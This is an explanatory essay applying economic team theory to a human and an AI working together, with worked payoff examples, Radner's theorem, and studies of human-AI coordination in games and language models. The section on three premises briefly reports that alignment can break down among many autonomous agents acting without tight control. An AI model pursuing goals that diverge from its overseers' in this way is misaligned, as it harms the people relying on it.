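# Human and AI as One Team: Shared Goal, Different Information

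## Team theory and why it fits a human working with an AI

Team theory, a branch of economics and decision theory, studies which decision rules and messages work best for decision makers who want the same outcome but know different things. For example, a doctor and a diagnostic AI both work toward a correct diagnosis, but each has only part of the evidence. The doctor has examined the patient, watched her walk and heard her describe the pain. The AI, trained on millions of patient records, has found a pattern in her file that the doctor has no time to look for.

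In *Jacob Marschak*, a memoir of the economist who founded team theory, Arrow defined a team as an organization whose members want the same things and start from the same beliefs, but learn different things and make different decisions. The members have nothing to bargain over because they share preferences, but they still have to solve the problem created by their different information.

### The team problem

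A *state* s is a full description of the facts that affect the outcome and that no member fully knows: here, the patient's true condition and every sign of it. The *common payoff* u(s, a₁, a₂) scores the result when the state is s, the doctor does a₁ and the AI does a₂. The *information structure* specifies what each member observes in each state, y₁ = η₁(s) for the doctor and y₂ = η₂(s) for the AI, including any messages between them. A *decision rule* δ turns an observation into an action, so that a₁ = δ₁(y₁) and a₂ = δ₂(y₂). Once the states have probabilities, every pair of rules has an *expected payoff*, the average of u over all the states, weighted by how likely each one is:

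E[u(s, δ₁(η₁(s)), δ₂(η₂(s)))]

*Trends in the Theory of Decision-Making in Large Systems* (Varaiya, 1972) and *Organizational Economics with Cognitive Costs* (Garicano and Prat, 2011) present the theory in essentially this form. Often the AI's only action is to send a recommendation. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) models such a case, in which a physician has her own information H, receives a signal A from the AI, and applies a rule that maps (H, A) to a diagnosis.

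*Team Theory and Decentralized Resource Allocation* (Arrow, 1982) states the team problem as choosing the rules for all members jointly and in advance, to make the expected payoff as large as possible.

In an example with invented numbers, a patient may need an emergency operation. The doctor decides whether to keep her fasting, and an AI that runs the hospital's schedule decides whether to hold an operating theatre. She needs the operation only if her abdomen is tender, which only the doctor can check, and her records contain a certain pattern, which only the AI has checked for. Each sign is present with probability 1/2, independently of the other. A needed operation adds 8 to the team's payoff, but it can go ahead only if she has fasted and a theatre is free. Each preparation reduces the payoff by 1.

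If both members knew both signs, they would prepare only when both were present, and the expected payoff would be (8 − 2)/4 = 1.5. Without communication, each member has four possible rules: always prepare, never prepare, prepare when its own sign is present, or prepare when it is absent. That makes 16 pairs of rules. In the best pair, each member prepares when its own sign is present. This pair earns 6 when both signs are present, loses 1 in each of the two cases with a single sign, and earns nothing when neither is present. Its expected payoff is (6 − 1 − 1 + 0)/4 = 1, which is 0.5 less than if both members knew both signs.

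The example also shows why the two rules have to be chosen together. Suppose the AI's rule is never to hold a theatre. Fasting then lowers the payoff and brings no benefit, so the doctor's best rule is never to order it. Given that rule, the AI is right never to hold a theatre. The pair earns zero, and neither member can raise the payoff by changing its own rule alone, though changing both rules could. The next section derives a theorem of Radner's that gives conditions under which this cannot happen.

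Holding a theatre only when both signs are present would beat all four of the AI's rules. The AI cannot do this, because it does not know whether the abdomen is tender. Arrow called this restriction *informational feasibility*. A decision can depend only on what its maker knows, just as an allocation can use only the resources that exist. So if two states look the same to a member, the member must do the same thing in both. In *Team Problems and Stochastic Programming*, Evstigneev, Vanaei and Zhitlukhin (2025) write the restriction as an equation, in which a member's action must equal its own average over the states that the member cannot tell apart. They can then attach "shadow prices on information" to the restriction, which measure roughly what the team would gain if it were slightly looser.

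Informational feasibility is also why it matters who decides. In a team, some differences in information never go away. Imas, Koh and Legg (2026), in *Organizing Intelligence*, point out that much human knowledge is tacit, and that handing work to someone else reduces that knowledge to a lossy summary. A doctor, for example, cannot type everything she noticed during an examination into a prompt. In the older economics of planning, by contrast, Arrow observed that the parts of an organization end up sharing all the relevant information, after which it makes no real difference who decides.

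### History

Jacob Marschak was born in Kiev in 1898 and directed the Cowles Commission, an economic research group in Chicago, from 1943 to 1948. According to Arrow's memoir, his most distinctive contributions came later. His study of the value of information, which depends on the best use one can make of it, led him to the limits of communication and then to organizations. In *Elements for a Theory of Teams*, Marschak (1955) drew on the theory of the firm, statistical decision theory, game theory and the theory of communication, and acknowledged the encouragement of the US Office of Naval Research. He modestly introduced the team as a first step and "a particularly simple form of organization".

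Roy Radner worked at the Cowles Commission from 1951. He wrote his dissertation, "Team Decision Functions", under the statistician Leonard Savage, according to Duke University Libraries, and completed it in 1956. Radner and Marschak's discussion paper *Team Decision Problems* (1955) was not published until 1962. It established when a set of rules is optimal in a static team, meaning one in which no member's observation depends on another member's action. Marschak and Radner circulated a draft chapter of their book, *Economic Theory of Teams. Chapter 2*, in 1958, and the full book appeared in 1972. By then they were treating information as something to design. The book covers the value of information, the choice between a timely report and a complete one, and the best network for an organization, according to *A Theory of Information Architecture for Networked Decisions* (2026).

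Work on team theory then slowed. Varaiya, surveying the field in the year the book came out, knew of only two regularly cited applied papers, one on airline reservations and one on a sales organization. He suspected that the labour of computing optimal rules might be the reason. Garicano and Prat write that economists' interest moved to noncooperative games, though some have since returned to team theory. Evstigneev and colleagues see substantial progress over the last two decades. Researchers now apply the theory to AI as well. *The Collaboration Tax* (2026) treats two language models working together as Marschak's two-member team, and Park, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *TeamGym*, build team problems for AI agents out of real contracts, company filings, medical papers and software.

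### Single deciders, games and paid agents

Informational feasibility also constrains a single decision maker, who can nevertheless use everything he or she knows in every choice. In a team, one member can use what the other knows only if a message conveys it. In the operating-theatre example, one decision maker who knew both signs would earn 1.5, while the pair without communication earns 1. *The Collaboration Tax* proves in general that no pair can beat one decision maker who has everything the two of them have and uses it optimally. Optimal use is a strong condition, and real doctors and AIs do not meet it.

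A team is formally a game of incomplete information in which all players have the same payoff. Garicano and Prat derive two guarantees from this. First, better information for one member can never lower the team's expected payoff, since that member could keep using its old rule. Second, when the members' rules are jointly optimal, each member's rule is also optimal given the others', so no member has a reason to depart from it. Neither guarantee holds for games in general. For example, a car owner who knows the car's faults may find no buyer at a price that both sides would have accepted if neither had known anything.

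The relation between a principal and a paid agent is a game of this kind. *Roy Radner and incentive theory* (Maskin, 2001) gives a small example in which an agent can work or shirk. Working costs the agent 1/8 and produces an output of 2 or 0 with equal chances, while shirking produces 0 for certain. In a team, the agent works because the expected output of 1 exceeds the cost. A principal who sees only the output must use pay to get the agent to work. On a fixed wage the agent shirks, so the payment after high output must exceed the payment after low output by at least 1/4. Payments of 3/4 and 1/4 meet this condition and leave an average of 1/2 for the principal and 3/8 for the agent after the cost of working. If the agent dislikes risk, the variation in pay adds a further cost that a team would not incur.

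In *Incentives in Teams*, Groves (1973) says employees form a team with the head of their organization if they share the head's preferences *or behave as if they did*. This definition can include machines because it doesn't depend on what the members think. Thomas Marschak (2006), in *Organization Structure*, likewise put "loyal and selfless team members" and "well-programmed robots" in the same category. An AI draws no wage and has no career to protect, so the usual reasons for treating a colleague as a paid agent don't apply. But the AI may not be well programmed, and a later section works out what happens to delegation when its goals differ from the human's.

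### Three premises

The theory assumes that the members share a goal, agree on the probabilities, know each other's rules, and each make good use of what they know.

The argument just given is part of the case for a shared goal. Imas and colleagues contrast people, who have private career concerns, with copies of a single AI model, which can pursue a common objective. They also warn that alignment can break down when many agents interact without tight organizational control, citing cybersecurity evaluations in July 2026 that involved roughly 1,200 agents. But those agents worked autonomously and in large numbers, which is very different from a system that suggests diagnoses to one doctor.

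Varaiya called agreement on the probabilities crucial, because the theory cannot express a disagreement that comes from differing expectations. An AI has one advantage over a human colleague here, because it turns cases into recommendations in a stable way that anyone can estimate by running it on many cases. Getting people to use what such tests show is difficult. Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid (2026), in *Learning from an Unknown DGP*, asked 377 US residents to look at photographs of faces and state the probability that each person was over 21. Participants could revise their answers after seeing an AI's verdict that the person was "more likely" over or under 21. The experimenters told about half of them how accurate the AI was and how often it gave each verdict for each age group. By Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, such a verdict should move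 a middling estimate more than an extreme one. Participants instead revised their estimates most when the AI contradicted an extreme one, whether or not they had the accuracy figures.

That result also bears on the premise about good use of information, for which the evidence is worse. Kovach and colleagues also summarize a 2023 study by Agarwal, Moehring, Rajpurkar and Salz, whose estimates suggested that radiologists gave the AI's predictions too little weight relative to their own view and neglected the dependence between the two. Amin and colleagues show that a physician who neglects such dependence, and so counts shared evidence twice, may decide worse after an informative recommendation. The first guarantee above rules this out in a team. In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025), clinicians' diagnostic accuracy on cases where the AI was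 inaccurate fell from 63% alone to 53% with AI help. This is weaker evidence of poor use of information, because someone who made perfect use of a generally reliable adviser would also lose accuracy on the cases where the adviser was wrong, and would gain more elsewhere. AI agents have difficulties too. Across eight language models, Park and colleagues found that success rates were 22.9 percentage points lower when several agents each held part of the decisive facts than when one model held them all.

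The premise that team members use their information well is the least secure of these for a human and an AI. People fail to do so even in experiments that pay them for accuracy, so conflicting goals are very unlikely to be the cause, and even when they can see the AI's error rates. Conflicting goals might do more damage where they occur, but the evidence for them here comes from agents acting on their own.

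The model is still useful as a benchmark. Amin and colleagues define the value of information as the most it could reduce expected losses if its holder used it optimally, which makes it an upper limit on what any real user can gain. They split the realized benefit of an AI's help into the marginal value of its information and a penalty for imperfect use. Suppose the doctor and the scheduling AI tell each other everything but still average only 1.2, when the upper limit is 1.5. They lose the other 0.3 by using the information poorly, and more communication won't recover it. Without knowing the upper limit, nobody could tell whether a pair needs a better communication channel or better training.

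### Who decides, by what rule, after what communication

Radner (2018), in his dictionary entry on teams, gave team theory two tasks: allocating decisions and information among the members, and finding efficient rules given that allocation. For a human and an AI, it helps to separate the decisions from the information and ask who decides, what rule they follow, and what the two communicate beforehand.

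In the operating-theatre example, the choice of rule alone raises the pair's expected payoff from 0, when neither ever prepares, to 1, when each acts on their own sign. If the doctor also reports whether the abdomen is tender, the AI holds a theatre only when both signs are present, and the expected payoff rises to (6 − 1)/4 = 1.25. A report from the AI to the doctor adds another 0.25, so a report is not worth making if the time and attention it takes are worth more than that. Handing both choices to the doctor, with no report from the AI, gives (6 − 2)/4 = 1, the same as acting separately. This tie depends on the two signs being equally common. If the abdomen were tender only a quarter of the time, acting separately would earn the pair 0.25, and leaving both choices to the doctor would earn 0.5.

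## Choosing the two members' decision rules together

As the operating-theatre example showed, a pair can have bad rules that neither member can improve by changing only their own. Finding the best rules requires comparing whole pairs. This is hard in general, but Radner found a large class of teams in which it is easy.

### Member-by-member optimality

A pair of rules is *member-by-member optimal* if neither member can raise the expected payoff by changing only its own rule. The standard term is "person-by-person optimal", which *Convex Analysis in Decentralized Stochastic Control, Strategic Measures and Optimal Solutions* (Yüksel and Saldi, 2016) uses as another name for a Nash equilibrium, in which no player in a game gains by changing strategy alone. Jointly optimal rules always have this property, because if one member could raise the payoff by changing its rule, the original pair would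 not be jointly optimal.

The converse is false. Suppose a hospital has a new protocol, A, and an old one, B, for preparing patients for surgery, and the doctor and the scheduling AI each follow one of them. The payoff is 10 if both follow A and 6 if both follow B. If they follow different protocols, the preparations don't match, the operation can't go ahead, and the payoff is 0. When both follow B, neither can improve the payoff by switching alone, since that would reduce it to 0, but switching together would raise it by 4.

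Changing gradually doesn't help either. Suppose each member now uses A for a random half of the patients, independently of the other. They both use A a quarter of the time and both use B a quarter of the time, so the expected payoff is (10 + 6)/4 = 4, less than before. The doctor gains by switching to A only if she thinks the AI will use A with a probability p above 3/8, since 10p must be more than 6(1 − p).

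### Radner's theorem

Radner's theorem gives conditions under which a pair can't get stuck like this. Each action must be a number that can vary continuously, such as a dose. In every state, the payoff must be a smooth and strictly concave function of the two actions taken together. Strict concavity means that the payoff halfway between any two different pairs of actions is higher than the average of the payoffs at those two pairs. In the protocol example, the payoff at the halfway point is 4, which is lower than the average of 8. Finally, the team must be static, meaning that neither member's action affects what the other observes. According to the summary in *On the Existence of Optimal Policies* (Gupta, Yüksel and colleagues, 2015), such a team has jointly optimal rules, and no other rules are member-by-member optimal.

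The proof is short. Let a₁ and a₂ be the actions that a member-by-member optimal pair of rules produces in state s, and let b₁ and b₂ be the actions that any other pair produces there. A concave function never rises above its tangent, so

u(s, b₁, b₂) ≤ u(s, a₁, a₂) + (b₁ − a₁) ∂u/∂a₁ + (b₂ − a₂) ∂u/∂a₂

with both slopes measured at (a₁, a₂). Now take the average over all the states in which the doctor makes one particular observation. She can't tell these states apart, so b₁ − a₁ is the same in all of them. The slope ∂u/∂a₁ must average zero over them, because otherwise she could gain by slightly raising or lowering her action whenever she made that observation. So the second term on the right averages zero. The third does too, by the same argument applied to the AI. This leaves the other pair with an expected payoff no higher than the first pair's.

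The argument fails if the doctor's action changes what the AI observes, because a change in her rule would then also change the AI's actions, and the slope ∂u/∂a₁ leaves that effect out. Witsenhausen's counterexample, which a later section explains, is a simple-looking team of this kind. Radner also used a technical condition called local finiteness, which Krainak and colleagues later replaced with weaker conditions. *Optimal Solutions to Infinite-Player Stochastic Teams and Mean-Field Teams* (2018) describes local finiteness as too restrictive for some applications. For a human and an AI, the requirement that actions be continuous is probably more restrictive. The theorem doesn't cover a doctor deciding whether to operate, because she can't adjust that choice by a small amount.

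A corollary covers teams with a quadratic payoff and jointly Gaussian signals, meaning that each signal, and every weighted sum of them, follows a bell curve. The best rules for such a team are linear, so each member multiplies its signal by a fixed number and may add a constant. The best estimate of one Gaussian signal from another is linear, so if the AI's rule is linear, the action the doctor expects from it is linear in her own signal, and so is her best response. One can therefore look for a linear pair in which each rule is the best response to the other, and by the theorem no other pair of rules, linear or not, does better.

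### A worked example

Suppose the doctor decides how many extra nurses to call in for the night, h, and an AI decides how many extra beds to open, a. Both numbers count from the usual level, in arbitrary units, and can be negative. The doctor sees x, a sign of how many nurses the ward will need, and the AI sees y, a sign of how many beds it will need. The payoff is

u = −h² − a² + 2qha + 2hx + 2ay

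The first two terms penalize large changes, and the last two reward each member for following its own signal. The number q measures how the actions interact. If q is positive, extra nurses are worth more when there are extra beds, and vice versa. The signals are jointly Gaussian with mean 0, variance 1 and correlation r.

The payoff is strictly concave in h and a jointly when q is between −1 and 1. If q were 2, the payoff would still be concave in each action separately, but the pair could make −h² − a² + 4ha grow without limit by raising h and a together. Radner's condition therefore concerns the two actions jointly.

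When the doctor sees x, the part of the expected payoff that she can affect is −h² + 2qhE[a|x] + 2hx, where E[a|x] is the action she expects from the AI. Setting the derivative to zero gives

h = x + qE[a|x]

So she follows her own signal and then adds q times what she expects the AI to do. If the AI's rule is a = ky, she expects it to do krx, because her best estimate of y is rx. Her best response is to multiply x by 1 + qrk. The AI's problem is the same with the letters exchanged, so a common multiplier k has to satisfy k = 1 + qrk, which gives

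k = 1/(1 − qr)

By Radner's theorem, these are the best separate rules. When both members use a multiplier k, the expected payoff is 4k − 2k²(1 − qr), which equals 2/(1 − qr) at the best k.

If the members pool their information, each knows both signals and the other's action. Then h = x + qa and a = y + qh, and solving the two equations gives h = (x + qy)/(1 − q²) and a = (y + qx)/(1 − q²). The expected payoff is 2(1 + qr)/(1 − q²).

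With q = 0.5, the results are as follows.

| | r = 0 | r = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Best multiplier k | 1 | 1.43 |
| Payoff of the best separate rules | 2.00 | 2.86 |
| Payoff if each member just follows its own signal (multiplier 1) | 2.00 | 2.60 |
| Payoff if each member estimates the pooled decision | 1.78 | 2.73 |
| Payoff of pooling | 2.67 | 3.47 |

When r = 0, the doctor's signal contains no information about the AI's signal. She knows that extra beds would make extra nurses more useful, but she expects the AI to open none on average, so she follows her own signal. When r = 0.6, a high x makes a high y likely. The doctor then expects the AI to open extra beds, so she calls in more nurses than her own signal alone would justify. The AI does the same for the same reason. If q were −0.5, nurses and beds would partly replace each other, and a doctor who expected the AI to open beds would call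 in fewer nurses. The best multiplier would fall to 0.77.

The fourth row shows the result of a natural shortcut, in which each member works out what it would do if it knew everything and then fills in the missing signal with its best estimate. This method is optimal for a single decision maker with a quadratic payoff, but not for a team. Gattami writes in *Deterministic Team Problems with Signaling* that researchers for a while believed it was optimal for teams too. With r = 0, the shortcut makes the doctor multiply x by 1.33, because under pooling the AI would also respond to x, and she should call in more nurses to match. But the AI can't see x and so can't respond to it, and the pair does worse than if each had just followed its own signal.

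The same reasoning works for any number of members. In *Static teams with common information*, Afshari and Mahajan restate Radner's general formula, which multiplies the interaction between two members' actions by the covariance of their signals. That is why q and r appear in k only as the product qr. The best rules come from solving a set of linear equations, which a computer can do quickly.

In their own example, four members arranged in a ring each estimate the same unknown number from a noisy measurement. They want their estimates to be close to the truth and to their two neighbours' estimates. A member working alone would halve its measurement to allow for noise, but the best rule for the team is to divide it by four. A member with an extreme measurement expects its neighbours to have less extreme ones, so it moves its estimate towards what they are likely to report. The total expected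 error is then 3, compared with 4 if each member gave its individually best estimate. So a member of a good team may report a number that is not its own best guess. That would matter to a doctor who took an AI's output as its best guess when its designers had tuned it for agreement.

### Adjusting in turn

Nobody has to solve these equations in advance if the members can adjust to each other. Take q = 0.5 and r = 0.6, and suppose the doctor and the AI both start with a multiplier of 1, for a payoff of 2.60. The AI's best response is 1 + 0.3 × 1 = 1.3, which raises the payoff to 2.69. The doctor's best response is then 1 + 0.3 × 1.3 = 1.39, which raises it to 2.84. The AI next moves to 1.417, and the payoff reaches 2.856. The highest payoff possible with separate rules is 2.857. Each new multiplier is 0.3 times as far from its optimal value as the one before.

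Başar (1975), in *Equilibrium Solutions in Two-Person Quadratic Decision Problems with Static Information Structures*, proved that this works much more generally. In the example, his condition is that q lies between −1 and 1. The members can start from any rules with finite variance, including nonlinear ones, and the signals need not be Gaussian. Suppose the AI's rule is wrong by an amount that varies with y. The doctor can respond only to the average of that error given what she sees, and averaging never increases an error's mean square. She then multiplies the average by q, which shrinks it. The AI's response shrinks the error in the same way, so with repeated responses it approaches zero. The iterative method in *Team Decision Theory for Linear Continuous-Time Systems* extends the result to two members who act continuously over time.

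In the protocol example, adjusting in turn changes nothing if both start with B. If the doctor starts with A and the AI with B, the result depends on who adjusts first, because that member adopts the other's protocol. If they adjust at the same time, they swap protocols and still don't match. So getting used to each other is a good way for a human and an AI to find the best rules in some jobs, but in others it just settles them into whatever they started with.

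### How hard it is to compute the best rules

Outside Radner's conditions, one could find the best pair of rules by trying them all. The operating-theatre example had only 16 pairs, but a member with two possible actions and 30 possible observations has 2³⁰ rules, about a billion. A quicker method is to fix one member's rule, find the other's best response one observation at a time, and repeat, switching members each time. However, this guarantees only a member-by-member optimal pair.

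Probably no fast method works for every team. Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis, in *On the Complexity of Designing Distributed Protocols*, asked whether two distant agents can reach compatible decisions without communicating. If each agent has two possible decisions, a computer can answer in polynomial time, which means the time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. If one agent has three or more, the question is NP-complete, so a fast method for it would also give a fast method for every problem whose solutions are easy to check. Tsitsiklis and Athans (1985), in *Decentralized Decision Making and Detection Problems*, found that the question is also NP-complete for three agents with two possible decisions each.

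Choosing the best rules is harder still for teams that act repeatedly. In *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes*, Bernstein and colleagues studied agents who act over a fixed number of steps, each with its own incomplete view of a changing situation. They proved, without relying on any unproved assumption about NP-complete problems, that even for two agents no algorithm can find the best rules in polynomial time in every case.

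These are worst-case results. Optimal rules can still be found for small teams, and for large ones with a helpful structure such as Radner's. But the results make it unlikely that a human and an AI in a complicated job are using jointly optimal rules, or that anyone could check whether they are.

### When the AI doesn't know the human's rule

Even if a hospital found the best pair of rules, developers could program only the AI's. The doctor would have to learn hers, and she already has habits. Kovach and colleagues' experiment in the previous section suggests that instruction may not change those habits much.

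How much this matters depends on the payoff. In the example with nurses and beds, with q = 0.5 and r = 0.6, suppose the developers give the AI the multiplier of 1.43 from the best pair of rules, but the doctor ignores the AI and uses 1. The pair earns 2.67. If the developers had accounted for her behavior, they would have given the AI a multiplier of 1.3, and the pair would have earned 2.69, less than 1% more. When the payoff varies smoothly, a small mistake about a partner's rule reduces it very little near its maximum. But if the developers choose protocol A for an AI whose doctor uses B, the pair earns 0 instead of 6.

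So the danger is greatest where several conventions would work and both members have to follow the same one. Experiments with AI partners have found many such cases.

### AI partners trained with one another

Researchers often study this problem in Overcooked, a video game in which two cooks share a kitchen and score points by delivering soups. An AI can learn such a game by *self-play*, practising with copies of itself. The copies settle on habits that suit each other, and nothing in the training favours human habits. Carroll and colleagues showed in 2019 that self-play agents fail with human partners in Overcooked, as recounted in *The Convention Gap* (Fukushima, Xiong and Moradi Pari, 2026).

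Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, examined a group of agents that had each learned by self-play. When standing in the bottom left corner of a ring-shaped kitchen with an onion, some agents tended to go up and circle clockwise, while others tended to go right and circle anticlockwise. Either direction works if both cooks choose it, so self-play had given different agents different solutions to the same problem.

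The card game Hanabi is closer to a real team problem because the players have different information. Each player sees the partner's cards but not their own, and has to decide which of their own cards to play. A hint can only name a colour or a number, and it points out all the partner's cards that match. Experienced players infer more from a hint than its literal content. To measure how much people gain from this, Fukushima and colleagues calculated the probability that each played card would fail, given the literal content of the hints and the visible cards, and compared it with how often the plays actually failed. The two rates would match on average if a partner's choices conveyed nothing beyond their literal content. Pairs of people failed 26.2 percentage points less often than the calculation predicted. The games came from a website whose community publishes a system of conventions,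 so casual players would probably show a smaller difference.

People who played with an AI failed an average of 16.4 percentage points less often than predicted, but the result depended heavily on which AI they played with. The games paired 228 people with three AIs. Two of these chose their hints by reasoning about what they wanted the human to do, and the third, called Outer, did not. By the literal calculation, people took similar risks with all three, playing cards that would fail about 40% of the time. They actually failed on 34.4% of their plays with Outer and 14.4% with the best of the others. Two participants supplied more than half of the plays, which would normally be a serious weakness, but the contrast with Outer also appeared within individual participants. The partner's hinting rule had a large effect even though the humans received no training.

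An AI can score well without sharing people's conventions. Fukushima and Puphal (2026), in *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions*, compared human games with five levels of trained agents. Agents at the first level learn to take hints literally, and each higher level can read more into them. Top-level agents scored 24.16 out of 25 when playing with each other, while human pairs averaged 18.52. But people made much more use of one kind of hint, which points to a card other than the ones it touches. After a colour hint of this kind, people failed 61 points less often than predicted from its literal meaning, compared with 14 points for the top-level agents. A person who gave such a hint to one of these agents would probably waste it.

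Conventions also seem to support one another. When Fukushima and Puphal blocked several conventions at once, the agents' score fell by 1.84 points. Blocking them one at a time lowered the score by a total of only 0.77, because the agents made up for the missing convention with the others. A new partner who lacks a whole set of conventions may therefore lower the team's score more than tests of single conventions would suggest.

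### Training with many partners

If developers can't know the human's rule, they can train the AI to do well on average with many possible rules. In the protocol example, an AI that will meet many different doctors should use A if more than 3/8 of them do. Practice partners that resemble people are hard to find. Carroll and colleagues used models of human players built from recorded games, but collecting the records is slow and expensive, according to *Partner-Aware Hierarchical Skill Discovery for Robust Human-AI Collaboration* (2026). Fictitious co-play instead uses a range of self-play agents, including their earlier, less skilled versions. Another method gives the practice partners hidden preferences, to imitate people who care about more than the score.

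Zhang and colleagues varied the kitchens as well as the partners. They first trained self-play agents across many computer-generated kitchens, then trained a new agent to work with all of those agents. During training, the new agent also had to predict what would happen next, which depends partly on what its partner does. In a simpler foraging game with an unfamiliar partner and layout, an agent trained only on varied layouts earned about half as much as one trained on both varied layouts and varied partners. Then 73 people played Overcooked in two kitchens with the new agent and with agents from five earlier methods. They scored highest with the new agent and rated it more adaptable and less frustrating than the others.

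The new agent also adjusted to its partner's skill. In one situation, it put its onion in the nearest pot if its partner was well trained, because that partner would probably fill the other pot. With a poorly trained partner, it went to the pot it could finish by itself. This is a best response like those in the worked example, where each member acts on what it expects the other to do. The experiment is good evidence that varied practice helps an AI cope with a stranger's habits. It is much weaker evidence about working with a stranger who knows different things, because neither cook in standard Overcooked has private information about the kitchen.

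### Language models

Language models learn from text that people wrote, so one might expect them to know people's conventions already. Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026) tested whether different models at least agree with one another in *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents*. In one game, the first player sees either a cat or a dog and can turn a light on or off without losing points. The second player sees only the light and guesses the animal. A right guess earns the pair 10 points, and a wrong one loses them 10. The first player can instead give up 5 points to show the animal directly, which guarantees a total of 5. Two players who agree on what the light means earn 10. Two strangers with no reason to prefer either meaning are right half the time and earn 0 on average, so they should show the animal.

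Gemini 3 Pro's reasoning described the choice as arbitrary and then concluded that "on" would usually mean the cat, while GPT-5.2's reasoning concluded that the natural meaning was the dog. Pairs of different models scored well below the safe 5. When the researchers told GPT-5.2 that its partner was an identical copy, it relied on the light almost every time, but always turned it on, whichever animal it saw. More capable models don't reliably do better. Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 showed the animal more often when they reasoned for longer, but the newer GPT-5.6 Sol showed it far less often than GPT-5.2.

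When all the models were given the same written principles of coordination, they consistently took the safe 5 in this game. The principles are an agreement made in advance, like a hospital's written protocol. Without such an agreement, how well models cooperate depends on the task. *Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning* (2026) reports that in full games of Hanabi, mixed pairs of language models reliably scored between what the weaker and the stronger model scored with copies of themselves, unlike older trained agents. One possible reason is that people have written a lot about how to play Hanabi, while there is no convention for whether a light means a cat. But Hayler and colleagues found similar failures in a simplified version of Hanabi, so familiarity with the game can't be the whole explanation.

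In *LLMs and people both learn to form conventions*, Jones, Lombardi and colleagues (2026) tested whether a person and a model can develop a convention together. One partner described an abstract figure made of simple shapes, and the other had to pick it out of a grid of ten. After each turn, the partners learned whether they had succeeded and swapped roles. Over 50 turns, accuracy rose from 81% to 93% for human pairs and from 56% to 99% for pairs of GPT-5 models. Mixed pairs began at 54% and reached only about 70%.

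Both kinds of partner could therefore learn the task, but in different ways. People mostly used comparisons, such as "the ice skater", and cut their descriptions from 20 words to 6. GPT-5 listed shapes and angles, and in pairs of models its descriptions stayed above 50 words. People in mixed pairs often proposed a short name that the model never adopted. With a human partner, GPT-5 was also no more likely to reuse a description that had worked than one that had failed, so these pairs lacked an important part of adjusting in turn.

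In a second experiment, the researchers told GPT-5 to use short comparisons, as people do. Its messages became as short as people's, and accuracy improved a little, but mixed pairs still did clearly worse than human pairs. The remaining difference may come from how people and models see the figures, which a change of style can't fix. The models are now more than a year old, and newer ones may do better. Still, Jones and colleagues cite another 2026 study, by Zeng and colleagues, in which mixed pairs also failed to develop conventions while describing pictures of baskets. A developer who expects users and an AI to work out good rules together should test that with real users first.

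## What the AI's information adds and how much of it people use

The examples so far took the two members' observations as given. A hospital that buys an AI for its doctors is choosing what one member of the team will observe. The AI's accuracy is a poor guide to how much it will help a doctor, because that depends on what she already knows and how well she uses the information it provides.

### The value of a signal

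Let v(S) be the value of a signal S as Amin and colleagues define it, which is the most that using S could reduce the expected loss. If H is the doctor's information and A is the AI's, the marginal value of the AI's information is

v(A|H) = v(A, H) − v(H)

where v(A, H) is the value of having both. Suppose one person makes both decisions in the operating-theatre example. Knowing either sign alone is worth 1 to that person and knowing both is worth 1.5, so the marginal value of the second sign is 0.5.

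A signal can also be worth more when added to another signal than on its own. In an example from Amin and colleagues, a disease affects 0.1% of patients. The doctor and the AI each catch 70% of the cases, and each raises a false alarm for 1% of healthy patients. Among 100,000 patients, 100 have the disease. The AI flags 70 of them and 999 healthy people, so a patient it flags has only a 6.5% chance of having the disease. The same is true of the doctor's flags. If the two make their mistakes independently, they both flag 49 of the sick patients and about 10 of the healthy ones. A patient flagged by both therefore has an 83.1% chance of having the disease.

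Now suppose treatment adds 1 to the payoff if the patient is sick and subtracts 1 if not, so it is worth giving only when the probability of sickness is above 50%. Neither flag alone would justify treatment, so each has a value of zero on its own. Together they are worth 49 − 10 = 39 per 100,000 patients, all of which is the marginal value of the AI's information.

If the AI instead made exactly the same mistakes as the doctor, perhaps because both read the same X-ray in the same way, it would be just as accurate but add nothing. A second flag would leave the probability at 6.5%. Amin and colleagues prove that the ratio of an AI's marginal value to its value alone can be any number from zero upwards. *The Value of Information in Human-AI Decision-making* (Guo, Hartline and colleagues, 2025) describes an extreme case that amounts to asking whether two fair coins landed differently. Seeing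 one coin doesn't help, but seeing both gives the answer.

### Overlap

Amin and colleagues model the evidence about a patient as many small, equally informative cues. The doctor and the AI each have some of the cues, and each averages its own into a single estimate. The overlap λ is the share of the AI's cues that the doctor also has.

The calculations use *precision*, which is 1 divided by the variance of an estimate's error. When estimates are independent, their precisions add. Let τ₀ be the precision of what everyone knows in advance, τ_H that of the doctor's estimate and τ_A that of the AI's, and let the loss be the squared error. Without the AI, the doctor's expected loss is 1/(τ₀ + τ_H), which is 0.5 if all three precisions are 1. If the AI's information did not overlap with the doctor's, adding the AI's estimate would reduce the expected loss to 1/3, so its marginal value would be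 0.167.

With overlap, the AI's estimate adds a precision of only

(1 − λ)² / (1/τ_A − λ²/τ_H)

When λ is 0.67, a third of the AI's cues are new to the doctor. The added precision is 0.20, and the marginal value falls to 0.045, though the AI is as accurate as before. The added precision is this low because the AI reports a single average of old and new cues, and she can't completely separate them. If it reported the average of its new cues only, the added precision would be 0.33 and the marginal value would be 0.071.

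In this model, a more precise AI always has a higher marginal value, and experts gain less from it than novices do. Overlap, by contrast, need not change as AIs improve. If each new generation collects more cues at random from the same pool of data, the proportions of cues that doctors already use and cues that they don't stay the same. Amin and colleagues therefore treat overlap as a property of the field of work, which changes when AIs gain access to new kinds of data or when doctors change what they look at. This conclusion depends heavily on the assumption of random collection, because a developer could deliberately train an AI on what doctors tend to miss.

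### Should the members observe the same thing?

In the rare-disease example, it was best for the doctor and the AI to have independent information. The economist Jacques Crémer asked in 1990 whether team members should in general observe the same thing or different things. The answer depends on how their actions interact.

A variant of the example with nurses and beds shows why. Both numbers now depend on one unknown, θ, the number of patients above the usual level who will arrive that night:

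u = −h² − a² + 2qha + 2(h + a)θ

θ follows a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. The doctor and the AI can either share one forecast, which equals θ plus an independent error of variance 1, or each have a separate forecast of the same quality. The best estimate of θ from one forecast is half the forecast. By the method of the previous section, each member multiplies its forecast by k = 1/2 + qρk, where ρ is the correlation between the forecasts. It is 1 if they share a forecast and 1/2 if they don't. The expected payoff is 2k, or 1/(1 − qρ).

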